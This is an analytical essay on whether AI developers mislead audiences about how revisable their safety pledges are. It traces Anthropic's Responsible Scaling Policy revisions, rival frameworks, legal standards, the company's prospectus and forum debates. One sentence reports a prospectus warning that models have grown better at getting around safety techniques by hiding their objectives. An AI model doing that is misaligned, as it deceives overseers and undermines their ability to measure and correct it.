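# Can silence about how revisable an AI safety pledge is amount to deception?

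## What AI safety pledges are, and the ways they can change

A safety pledge is an AI developer's public statement that it will or will not do something for the sake of safety. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, withdrew one of the best-known pledges. Since September 2023 it had committed to pause developing and releasing its models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, but it left that commitment out of the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic (2026) wrote in its announcement of the new version that the policy "was always planned to be a living document". Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, but that people had easily come away thinking it had bound itself to pause, and "Anthropic is responsible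 for that". One reader replied in the comments on that post at LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company.

The published text did include the power to revise the pledge. People disagree about whether a developer deceives its audience by giving that power little emphasis, or by letting people continue to believe that a pledge is firmer than it is.

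### Safety frameworks and if-then commitments

Developers make most of their pledges in a safety framework, a published policy on how they will test new models for severe risks and what they will do if a test reveals something dangerous. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the first, followed by OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such a policy, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the nonprofit that introduced the idea of such frameworks, found twelve published by December 2025.

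These frameworks are voluntary, and Anthropic (2026) still calls its own "a voluntary framework" online. Governments have begun to require something similar, and some developers have responded by publishing a second document. In May, for example, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets new Californian and European rules. It kept its Preparedness Framework as the foundation, including for practices that go beyond what the law requires.

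A company can also make a pledge outside any framework. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in a blog post that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic said it might extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its safety work by January. Anthropic also promised to try out a 14-day wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

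The typical pledge in a framework is an if-then commitment. Karnofsky set out the form in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer he wrote a few months before he joined Anthropic full-time. The developer sets a threshold, which is a capability that would make a model dangerous, and states the safeguards a model with that capability needs. If a model reaches the threshold without those safeguards, the developer delays release or further training until they are in place.

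In the primer's worked example, the threshold is the ability to coach a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. A developer whose model reaches this threshold may offer it only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice, and must store the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal them. A developer that cannot do both should not release the model or even keep it. In practice, this probably means pausing development earlier, at the first warning signs, because tests of dangerous capabilities are rough and a developer needs some margin for error.

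In 2026, OpenAI went through these steps within weeks. In August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI paused certain training and announced that it would rewrite its framework, as Kanchwala reported in *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. A breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had also alarmed OpenAI. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model, given suitable tools and access, could discover unknown flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out attacks on them without human direction at every stage. OpenAI had never before placed a model at the Critical level, which required stronger safeguards.

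### Four kinds of conditionality

An if-then commitment is conditional by design, and it states its condition openly. The duty arises only when a model reaches the threshold. Conditionality in general covers everything that makes a pledge less than absolute, and its other sources are easier to miss.

The most common way to change a pledge is through a revision clause, which lets the developer revise it. METR found that all twelve frameworks provide for updates, but only nine set conditions for halting a release and eight for halting development. Under the February 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in the company's governance. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect and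 log the differences, but the clause does not limit what may change.

A competitor clause is narrower. It lets the developer relax a pledge if rivals do not keep to similar limits, so an attentive reader at least knows what event would loosen the pledge and can watch for it. OpenAI reserved the right in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, on the conditions that it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's earlier policy had such a clause in a footnote. Williams and Freund argue in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research group GovAI, that the footnote made every commitment in the old policy conditional in principle.

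The wording of a pledge can also give the developer discretion. OpenAI's framework, as METR excerpts it, bars the release of a model with "High" capabilities until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive appoints, makes the final decision and may accept whatever risk remains. The developer can therefore decide that its safeguards are sufficient without amending the framework or pointing to a rival, and an outsider who disagrees will struggle to show that it broke its word.

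The last kind appears nowhere in the pledge's text. A developer may publish a pledge and mean it for the time being, but be ready to drop it once it becomes burdensome. This readiness is hard to prove because it is a fact about what people inside the company think. The February episode may be an example. Karnofsky wrote that he had been pushing for the change for about a year, during which the old commitments stood on Anthropic's website. He saw no plausible way to meet the policy's highest security demands in the time available without a pause that might last years, which he thought would be a mistake. He also did not believe that any leading AI company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this.

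That is strong evidence of what one senior adviser thought, but weaker evidence about Anthropic. Karnofsky was speaking only for himself, and he had to push for a year, which suggests that others at the company were not yet persuaded.

The ways a pledge can change reinforce one another. A bare revision clause may be harmless if the developer would use it only to improve its tests. If the developer is also ready to drop the central promise, the same clause turns "we will pause" into something closer to "we will pause if we still think it wise". A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* made roughly this complaint, saying that the condition that mattered in the end was whether Anthropic's leaders thought pausing was a good idea.

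An invented example will help test the legal rules later. Suppose a developer publishes a safety framework that opens with "We will not train a more capable model until these safeguards are in place" and then clearly lists the safeguards. Twenty pages later, a section on governance includes the sentence "We may revise this policy." The pledge has no competitor clause, and its wording leaves the developer little discretion, so any fault must come from the revision clause, its placement, or the developer's private intentions.

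### Breach, revision and misleading silence

Accounts differ on what Anthropic did in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company "dropped" its pledge. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments. Anthropic described the change as restructuring the policy. These accounts raise three separate questions: whether the developer broke the pledge, whether it changed the pledge in the proper way, and whether it misled its audience about how easily the pledge could change.

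A company breaches a pledge when its conduct violates the text in force at the time. By Anthropic's account, it committed no breach in February, because it rewrote its policy before reaching the levels at which the hardest requirements would have applied. But Anthropic itself judges whether it has reached those levels, and the judgment is not always easy. Two weeks before the rewrite, it determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross one of the policy's thresholds for automating AI research, but conceded that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence.

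It is even harder for outsiders to establish that a company has broken a pledge. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided eight commitments that companies made to the US government from 2023 on into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies on them. The average score was 53 percent, with OpenAI highest at 83 percent and Apple lowest at 13 percent. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on the security of model weights. But the researchers counted only what companies had published about themselves, so a company that scored zero may have secured its model weights without saying so publicly. They also found much of the commitments' wording too vague to determine what would count as compliance.

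Whether a developer changed its pledge properly depends on the procedure it set for itself. Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, most of them with modest changes. In its online version log, Anthropic (2026) disclosed both a breach and a revision of the same deadline. In October 2024 the company admitted that it had finished a round of tests three days after the policy's three-month deadline, which was a trivial breach. The new version it released that day revised the policy by extending the interval to six months.

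Misleading silence is independent of the other two, as the sample pledge shows. If the developer trains its next model without the safeguards and leaves the text unchanged, it has broken the pledge, but it may have misled nobody about the revision clause. If instead the board approves an amendment, and the developer publishes it that morning and starts training in the afternoon, the developer has followed its own procedure. People who had relied on the opening sentence may still have a complaint about what they were led to believe months or years earlier. They could have the same complaint if the developer never amended the pledge, since anyone who took a revisable promise for a fixed one was mistaken from the first day. A later change does not create that mistake, but it reveals it and may be evidence of what the developer had in mind.

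Not every mistake of this sort amounts to deception. Companies often change their policies, and most people know it. Karnofsky wrote that he had always regarded the original policy as a first version, open to change. Critics in the LessWrong thread replied that they had expected adjustments to the tests and safeguards, but not the removal of the promise to pause. Williams and Freund, who came to favor the new policy on balance, still thought Anthropic had given the impression of a binding commitment and had failed to correct it. The disagreement is over how much change a reasonable audience already assumes is possible, and the same question arises in the law on deception.

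### The two bodies of law

Consumer-protection laws prohibit sellers from misleading people who buy or use their products. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general federal ban on deceptive business practices, and only the FTC can sue under it. Each state also has its own statute, which its attorney general enforces. Most of these statutes also let consumers sue, though often only if they lost money. Someone who pays for one chatbot over another because its maker promised to put safety first is the kind of buyer these laws are meant to protect.

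Securities law also protects people who trade in shares and other investments. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can sue a company that misleads them, and federal prosecutors can bring criminal charges in serious cases. Investors can sue too, but under the main antifraud rule they must have bought or sold, so someone who merely held on to shares because of a misleading statement generally has no claim. People who buy shares from a public offering have a further claim if the registration statement, which the company files to sell the shares, was misleading. The antifraud rule also covers shares in private companies, so it applied to AI developers well before any of them went public.

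Anthropic's audience of investors has grown a great deal since its shares began trading on Nasdaq in November 2026. The shares rose roughly 7 percent at the market's opening when Amodei announced the training delay on November 30, Nolan reported. One morning's price cannot show that investors valued the caution, especially since the same blog post covered much else. But a safety pledge now reaches people who may trade on it within minutes.

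Neither body of law protects everyone who might feel deceived. Some of the angriest readers in February follow AI safety closely, and one wrote that many had made career decisions based on the promise to pause. A researcher who took a job because of a pledge, or an official who argued for lighter regulation because of one, is not acting as a customer or an investor.

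## What the pledges and a prospectus say about revision

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on September 19, 2023. The opening paragraph contained both sides of the later dispute. In one sentence, Anthropic called the document "a public commitment to a concrete framework" and said that the framework "will evolve over time". Anyone who read that sentence would know that the text could change. Readers had to go further to learn how much it might change and what could prompt a change, and the answers shifted as Anthropic rewrote the policy.

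### The promise of 2023

The policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which Anthropic based loosely on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. The company put its then-current models at ASL-2. ASL-3, the next level up in danger, required stronger security and harder tests before release. On page 2, in the body of the text, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling" of its models, or delay their release, whenever it could build them faster than it could meet the safety requirements for their level. It repeated the promise on page 4 and in its testing procedure. On page 10 it promised to manage its "plans and finances to support a pause", which suggests that it considered a pause a real possibility.

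On page 5, Anthropic wrote that it expected its ASL-3 requirements to be "difficult, binding constraints". Economists call a constraint binding when it actually limits what someone does, and the rest of the sentence fits that meaning, since it is about the effort and investment needed to meet the requirements. A reader who doesn't know this usage could easily take the phrase to mean that Anthropic had bound itself.

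The revision clause is on page 10, as the first item in a list of procedural commitments. The board had to approve any update after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and Anthropic would put the change into the document before acting on it. The clause did not limit what the board could change, but Anthropic wrote that it expected "most updates to this process to be incremental", such as adding a new safety level or slightly modifying the tests or security procedures. The critics who said in 2026 that they had expected adjustments to the tests, but not the removal of the promise to pause, had expected roughly the kind of updates page 10 describes.

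The word "most" allows for exceptions, and Anthropic described one directly below. In an "extreme emergency" it could imagine "a substantial loosening of these restrictions". Its example was a rogue state or other clearly bad actor building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, when AI would itself help with the defense. Anthropic would loosen its limits only in consultation with governments, and would present its case publicly as far as possible. Such an extreme example may have led readers to infer that ordinary commercial competition would not be enough.

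A footnote on page 5 supports the same reading and is close to the opposite of a competitor clause. A model's safety level depends on how much danger it adds to a baseline, such as what people can already do with search engines. Anthropic left other companies' language models out of that baseline to avoid a "race to the bottom". It reasoned that a rival's dangerous model would not excuse Anthropic for building one too.

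Anthropic emphasized the pause when it described the policy to outsiders. It wrote in its announcement that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety procedures fall behind. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's answer to a British government request, calls the commitment to pause perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect" and describes the whole policy as something the company was "unilaterally adopting". Officials reading that answer would have learned that the pause did not depend on anyone else.

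### A footnote about rivals

Anthropic rewrote the policy on October 15, 2024. In the first sentence of the new executive summary, Anthropic called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks at acceptable levels. The same sentence appears in the introduction and in the summary of the version Anthropic published in March 2025.

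The pause moved to section 6.2, on pages 10 and 11, where it became the last of several steps. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy could approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. If those fell short, Anthropic would withdraw the model from use or delete its weights. It would also stop training any model of equal or greater capability until its security met the standard. The policy therefore still promised a pause, but Anthropic predicted that such restrictions "should rarely be necessary", so a careful reader would have thought one unlikely.

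The revision clause was on page 12, and the competitor clause was in a footnote to it, footnote 18. The competitor clause applied if another developer passed one of the policy's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. In that case, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because its own models would add little to the total risk. Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and to invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

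This gave Anthropic much more room than the 2023 emergency clause. The rival no longer had to be a rogue state, and Anthropic no longer had to consult the authorities before loosening its limits. The footnote also nearly reversed the 2023 footnote about other companies' models, because the danger from rivals could now justify weaker safeguards at Anthropic.

A reader who relied on the changelog at the back of the policy would not have learned this. Anthropic lists what it considers the most notable changes of October 2024 under eleven headings, including the interval between tests and the rules for trusted users, but none of them mentions rivals. Anthropic introduces the list by writing that the update keeps "our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards.

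Anthropic itself later left out the footnote's competitor clause when it described the old policy. In the introduction to the February 2026 version, it wrote that its previous policy had committed it to reduce the risks from its own models "without regard to whether" other leading developers did the same. Many outsiders had understood the old policy that way, but Williams and Freund thought the competitor clause had made every commitment conditional. Anthropic's description is evidence that the main text of the old policy read as an unconditional promise, even to people who knew the document well. It may also be loose drafting, since Anthropic was contrasting two approaches and had a reason to emphasize the difference.

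### The promise to define ASL-4

A smaller pledge is the policy's clearest case of a change that Anthropic disclosed in one place and did not mention in another. In 2023, Anthropic had not yet worked out what its fourth safety level, ASL-4, would require. On page 3 of the first version, it promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". On page 4, it promised more specifically to have the tests for ASL-4 ready before it first trained an ASL-3 model. The pledge was meant to ensure that rules for the next model would always be in place.

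Anthropic withdrew this pledge in version 2.1, on March 31, 2025. It stated openly in the changelog that it had "decided not to maintain a commitment" to define each level before reaching the one below. It explained that dangerous capabilities do not naturally arrive in discrete levels, and that it would instead reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

Anthropic described the same version as "minor updates" on the web page that records the policy's history. The page mentioned the new commitment to reconsider the thresholds but not the old commitment that it replaced.

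The omission became public that May, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. A freelance journalist reported that the company might have abandoned one of its earliest promises, since its policy lacked the ASL-4 tests promised in 2023. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. The spokesperson also rejected the suggestion that Anthropic could update its commitments at any time, saying that changes had to go through the board and the Trust. After the article was published, Anthropic added that its current policy defined the capabilities that would call for ASL-4 protections. The journalist answered that the original promise had also covered detailed tests, but added a clarification to the article that a marked-up comparison linked from the history page did discuss the change.

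Both sides had a point. Anthropic had removed the pledge before the release, so it did not breach the policy in force, and anyone who opened the right document could find the change and the reason for it. At least one critic withdrew the accusation after an Anthropic employee pointed out that the company had tested the new model against two ASL-4 thresholds. But the approval procedure that the spokesperson cited, which governs who may change the policy, does not ensure that people who remember the old pledge will learn of its removal.

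Anthropic's logs are sometimes more detailed. A week or so before the same release, it narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders, such as employees able to steal a model's weights. Anthropic called this "a minor revision, amending a footnote", but it also stated in the web page entry exactly whom the new footnote excluded, so a reader could dispute that the change was minor from the entry alone.

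The marked-up comparisons, known as redlines, are the easiest way to see what has changed. As of May 2026, the history page linked to redlines for version 2.2 and the three small revisions made that spring, but not for versions 2.0, 2.1 or 3.0. Those three include the two complete rewrites and the version that dropped the ASL-4 pledge. A redline of a complete rewrite would be of little use, though, because nearly all the text would be marked as changed.

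### The rewrite of 2026

In version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, Anthropic moved the policy's main limitation from a footnote to the introduction. On page 3, it separated the plans it expected to carry out whatever others did from its recommendations for the whole industry, and wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its reason was that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the world might end up less safe.

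According to Futurism, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that the company no longer felt "it made sense for us to make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead". Yet Anthropic had told the British government that it was adopting the original policy unilaterally. After the February 2026 rewrite, it would be hard to argue that the policy itself conceals how much depends on rivals. Williams and Freund preferred this honesty about constraints to commitments that a company would not follow, though they worried that other developers would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

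Anthropic's shorter descriptions of the rewrite are less direct. Anthropic opened its announcement by saying it was updating the policy "to reinforce what has worked well to date", to improve it where necessary, and to add measures for transparency and accountability. On the history page, Anthropic called the new version a comprehensive rewrite that added a roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on risk. It did not mention the pause there, but linked to an explanation of its reasoning.

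The changelog entry is even shorter, with one sentence calling the update a comprehensive rewrite and another linking to the announcement. By comparison, Anthropic described the 2024 changes under eleven headings and a minor revision in July 2026 in five numbered points. The revision clause in force before the rewrite required Anthropic to record any differences from the previous text in a changelog. Linking to a blog post arguably meets that requirement, but a reader could not learn from the changelog itself what happened to the promise to pause.

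Anthropic also changed the notice it promises. In 2023 it promised to put updates into the document before implementing them, and in 2024 to publish the new text "before any changes take effect". Since version 3.0, it has promised to publish the new text "prior to or on its effective date". The practical difference is small, because the older clauses did not set a minimum notice period either. Under every version, people who relied on a pledge could learn of its removal too late to respond.

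A narrower promise to delay remains in Appendix A (page 16), where Anthropic has reversed the competitor clause. The old clause let the company weaken its safeguards if a rival behaved badly. The new one commits it to delay in only two situations. In the first, Anthropic has a clear lead in building what it calls a highly capable model, and the delay lasts only as long as it believes that lead is significant. In the second, all the competitors that have such models, or are about to, can make a strong case that they have contained the catastrophic risks, and Anthropic must match their precautions before going on. Anthropic warned in the same appendix that it would often lack the information to tell whether either situation had arisen, and would have to use its judgment.

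These promises depend on the meaning of "highly capable", which Anthropic defines elsewhere and has since revised more than once. In February the test was whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. By July, under version 3.4, the test was whether Anthropic's models could replace its entire research staff at competitive cost, or whether progress had doubled in speed for reasons plausibly linked to automated research. Anthropic explained in the changelog that the threshold would not be met if AI tools were only offsetting a slowdown from other causes, even if progress was dramatically faster than it would have been without them. A developer can thus change when a pledge applies without rewording it. Anthropic disclosed this revision and its reasons clearly, but readers have to connect a definition near the front of the policy with an appendix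 at the back to see how the revision affects the promise to delay.

In April, after some readers had found the new policy unclear, Anthropic also clarified that it could still pause development whenever it thought that appropriate. By July, it was writing that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer, even in situations that the appendix does not cover. This describes an intention and leaves the decision with the company.

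Since the rewrite, Anthropic has kept better records of some changes. It calls the goals in its safety roadmap public goals rather than "hard commitments", and has promised to try not to lower a goal simply because it cannot meet it. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the full wording of goals it has completed or significantly altered. One completed goal was to find ways around its own safeguards at least as well as the outsiders it pays to look for them. The archive gives the date when Anthropic set the goal, its target date of January 2027, the company's "moderate confidence" of success, and its completion in October 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, has a section near the front on changes to the policy since the previous report. Readers of either document can see that something has changed without comparing two versions of a long text.

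The general summaries remain vaguer. In the section of its website on its voluntary commitments, Anthropic wrote in July 2026 that the policy "is designed to evolve" while "maintaining this fundamental commitment to safety". It described the February rewrite as an update to reflect its current understanding of AI and how to reduce catastrophic risk. Both statements are true, but a reader who knew only the original policy would not learn from them that Anthropic had dropped its unconditional promise to pause. Version 3.4 was still the current policy when Anthropic last updated its policy page, on December 2, 2026.

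### Other developers' clauses

Like Anthropic, METR made allowances for rivals when it set out the idea of such policies in September 2023. It proposed an escape clause for a developer that felt compelled to continue because others were racing ahead, provided the developer said openly that it was using the clause. This condition does not make the pledge firmer, but it ensures that people find out when a developer departs from it.

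OpenAI's competitor clause meets METR's condition, since the company promised to acknowledge publicly any adjustment it made because of a rival. OpenAI also explained the clause in the post announcing its revised framework, where casual readers were more likely to see it than in a footnote. Anthropic's 2024 footnote nearly met the condition. The company promised to acknowledge how dangerous AI systems, including its own, had become, but not to announce that it was invoking the clause. Its ordinary revision procedure would have required it to publish any resulting change to the policy.

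Google DeepMind made a broader reservation in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It presented some of its safeguards as recommendations for the industry and warned that its own adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones. Anthropic took much the same position a year later, but it had to withdraw an earlier promise to do so.

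The commitments companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 combine a firm promise with an open-ended power to revise. The companies promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. They also noted in the preamble that their approaches might evolve with the science, and promised to publish updates explaining any such changes and the reasons for them. Of these texts, only the Seoul commitments include a promise to give reasons for every change.

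| Pledge | What permits change | Where it stands | Notice promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1.0 (2023) | Board approval; looser limits in an extreme emergency | Body, page 10 | New text before the change begins |
| Anthropic, version 2.0 (2024) | Board approval; lower safeguards if a rival creates serious risk | Body and footnote, page 12 | New text before the change takes effect |
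| Anthropic, versions 3.0 to 3.4 (2026) | Board approval; promises to delay only in certain competitive situations | Introduction, governance section and Appendix A | New text by the day it takes effect |
| OpenAI (2025) | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Announcement of the framework | Public acknowledgment of the adjustment |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | Companies' approaches may evolve | Preamble | Public updates with reasons |

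### What Anthropic told investors

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic made public its S-1, the registration statement for its initial public offering. Its prospectus has a different purpose from a safety framework. Anthropic must warn buyers about what could go wrong, and because it is liable for misleading them, it has a reason to state bluntly what it puts more gently in its other publications.

According to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), warnings fill about 94 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's prospectus. Anthropic told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that people inside the company share this concern. It also warned that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well they are aligned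 "may decline as a result". Under an if-then commitment, a developer can act on a threshold only if its tests show that a model has reached it, so a pledge may weaken in practice while its wording stays the same.

The prospectus appears to match the rewritten policy on whether Anthropic would slow down by itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from a close reading that the company will not pace the development of the most advanced AI on its own. It would let outside evaluators work inside the company, but the other measures would have to apply across the industry. Much the same position had been public since February in the policy's introduction. An investor who went back to Anthropic's 2023 statements would find a very different message.

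Anthropic seems to have been plainer with investors about its commercial reasons. In the policy, Anthropic justifies ending its unilateral commitment on safety grounds, arguing that a pause by one careful developer might leave the field to careless ones. In the prospectus, as Mowshowitz reads it, Anthropic tells investors that using AI to build better AI is the core of its business plan, and that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. The two reasons are compatible, but someone judging how long a pledge will last would want to know about the commercial one, because it suggests how much a long pause could cost the company.

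The prospectus also gives investors more information about who controls revision. The board consults the Long-Term Benefit Trust on changes to the policy. Anthropic describes the Trust as an independent body that helps protect the company's mission from short-term commercial pressure because it can elect board members, and over time a majority of them. Mowshowitz found in the filing that the founders will largely run Anthropic through a special class of share, and that they and the employees can together overrule the Trust. Founders may well defend a safety pledge more stubbornly than trustees would, but the Trust is not a firm check on changes to the policy if founders and employees can overrule it.

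Mowshowitz also thought that Anthropic was trying to sound as much like a normal company as possible, and that it played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If so, Anthropic emphasized different things to its two audiences. Lansing (2026), who read the filing for its mentions of safety and regulation, observed in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* that Anthropic has long made its stance on safety part of its brand. A customer who knows the brand might expect Anthropic to accept losses for the sake of caution, while a buyer of its shares might expect it to keep up with its competitors.

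Five weeks after the filing, Anthropic delayed the training of its next model. The policy allowed this, as the company had pointed out in April. Because the company was more cautious than its pledges required, it is harder to infer from the text alone how it will behave.

A reader who stopped at page 2 of the first policy would have seen a promise to pause but not who could change it, which comes on page 10. These documents don't show how far people read or what they took the promise to mean.

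## What informed readers say they understood

When Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, people who had followed the policy for years argued publicly about what they had taken it to mean. Most of them work on AI safety or write about it, and several work at Anthropic. Their posts show in unusual detail how one audience understood a safety pledge, though these readers knew far more about the company than most people do.

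### Karnofsky's account

Holden Karnofsky worked with METR on the idea of such policies in 2023, before he joined Anthropic. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* he wrote that many people saw the policy as "binding ourselves to the mast", as Odysseus did so that he could not follow the Sirens' song, but that he never had. He thought it could work as long as falling short would embarrass the company and lawmakers could later require what companies were already doing. A voluntary pause was not among his main goals. He would have pushed for a far less ambitious first version if he had known that people would treat any loosening as dishonorable.

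Still, he wished the original policy had not given "as big an impression as it did" of a unilateral commitment. Even the Anthropic staff carrying out the policy disagreed about what it required. Some thought the ASL-3 security standard covered theft by sophisticated insiders, while others thought the company was aiming for a lower level of security. Their disagreement makes it less surprising that outsiders also read the policy differently.

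Karnofsky argues against rigid commitments because it is hard to know in advance what will help. A commitment can keep a company from doing the wrong thing later, but if the company guessed wrong about what would help, it can also get in the way of doing the right thing. Staff may then neglect more useful safety work to comply with the letter of a rule they find unreasonable, and burdensome rules with little benefit may turn people against safety policies. He thought Anthropic's policy had worked best where the goal was ambitious but achievable. For example, Anthropic made its models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons, which he doubted it would have done without something like the policy. But the security goals for the next level were so far out of reach that they stopped feeling urgent.

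Karnofsky also thought that the promise to pause made it harder to be honest about risk, because declaring that a model had crossed certain thresholds would have such serious consequences for the company. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models lacked the relevant capabilities, though he did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable calls. A commenter who posts as aysja drew the opposite lesson, that a company under such pressure cannot be trusted to govern itself and should not respond by weakening its commitments.

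Whichever of them is right, the pressure suggests that people at Anthropic took the promise seriously while it was in force. Karnofsky also rejected the idea that the company could revise its policy at any time, because this revision had taken a year of hard work. Employees who told outsiders that the policy was binding may therefore have been describing how it felt to work under it.

### What employees told Habryka

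Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, recalled more than a dozen conversations in which Anthropic employees told him the policy bound the company. By his account in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the subject came up because he complained that Anthropic had broken an informal promise not to push forward the state of AI capabilities. Employees disputed that promise but told him that the policy was an explicit commitment and that he should hold Anthropic to its thresholds. Ruben Bloom, whom Mowshowitz quotes, remembers a similar sequence. In 2022, employees told him to worry less because Anthropic would not push the frontier, and when the company abandoned that position, the policy became the new reassurance.

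Habryka acknowledges that employees also told him Anthropic would revise the policy as it learned what made such a policy effective. This is close to the "incremental" updates that Anthropic predicted in the 2023 text. His complaint is that they led him to expect revisions of this kind, and that nobody told him Anthropic would keep to the policy only if other companies adopted something similar.

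At several events, Anthropic employees told Habryka that the company was aiming to protect its models from state-backed hackers and was ready to pause if it couldn't. He thought this goal was unachievable and predicted that Anthropic would change the requirement before having to meet it. He recalls that employees dismissed this and told him to defer to people with more experience in security.

But Habryka says that others were misled and that this affected their decisions. When people argued to him that American companies had to beat China, he would answer that China would just steal the models. Some replied that Anthropic had committed to preventing this, so it must be possible. They were treating the pledge as expert evidence of what was technically possible, and a revision clause would not have corrected that mistake. Another commenter, who had taken part in many discussions about funding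 this kind of security, said they had never heard anyone there cite Anthropic's policy. Habryka answered that he meant people outside computer security.

### Two meanings of "commit"

Habryka's written evidence was an exchange from 2023. A critic had complained that the policy did not make clear under what conditions Anthropic "would actually pause", for how long, or what safeguards would allow it to resume. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the critic had clearly not read the policy, and quoted its promise to pause, which appears in bold on page 2. Hubinger, who heads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests its alignment work, says on his forum profile that his posts do not represent the company's positions. But another employee marked his agreement with the reply, and Habryka described such exchanges as routine. He wrote that people who predicted Anthropic would use its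 power to revise the policy were often dismissed and insulted.

Hubinger replied in 2026 that Habryka was using the quotation as evidence for something it did not address. The critic had claimed that Anthropic's conditions for pausing were unclear, and Hubinger maintained that they were clear. Hubinger agreed that Anthropic could later change those conditions, but considered that a separate matter.

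Habryka responded with an analogy. Suppose a LessWrong user worries that the site will pass on private messages. Habryka tells the user that the privacy policy plainly commits the site never to do this, and that anyone who had read it would know. A week later he uses a clause far down in the policy to amend it, then sends the user's messages to strangers. When the user protests, he says he was only describing the policy as it stood at the time. Everything he told the user was true, but the user wanted to know what would happen to the messages, and he answered by citing a document he was free to change.

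Regulators have dealt with real privacy policies that companies later amended, but the comparison with Anthropic is imperfect. The user in the example has already handed over the messages and cannot get them back, while most readers of a safety pledge give up nothing so definite. Anthropic also changed its pledge more than two years later and, by its own account, before the hardest requirements applied.

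The analogy shows that the two men understood "commitment" differently. For Hubinger, a company commits to whatever its current policy requires, much as a shop has to honor its posted returns policy until it posts a new one. For Habryka, a company that commits to something gives up the option of deciding otherwise later. He suggested that an honest employee would have told the critic that the policy "does not commit Anthropic to anything" and that the company was publishing an internal document for transparency. An employee who said that in 2023 would have contradicted the policy's opening paragraph, where Anthropic called it a public commitment.

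The critic's word "actually" favors Habryka, because it makes the complaint about future conduct. The rest of the exchange better supports Hubinger. Habryka objected at the time that the security requirements were a checklist Anthropic could complete whenever it chose, so they would never force it to stop. Hubinger conceded that this made the promise fairly weak, but maintained that Anthropic had committed to pause in some circumstances. They were arguing about how demanding the conditions were, not whether Anthropic could rewrite them.

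The two then set up a prediction market on whether the security commitments would lead to a pause. Habryka later pointed out that the market's terms made no exception for a change in the policy. Mowshowitz reports that the market's odds of such a pause were near zero by April 2026.

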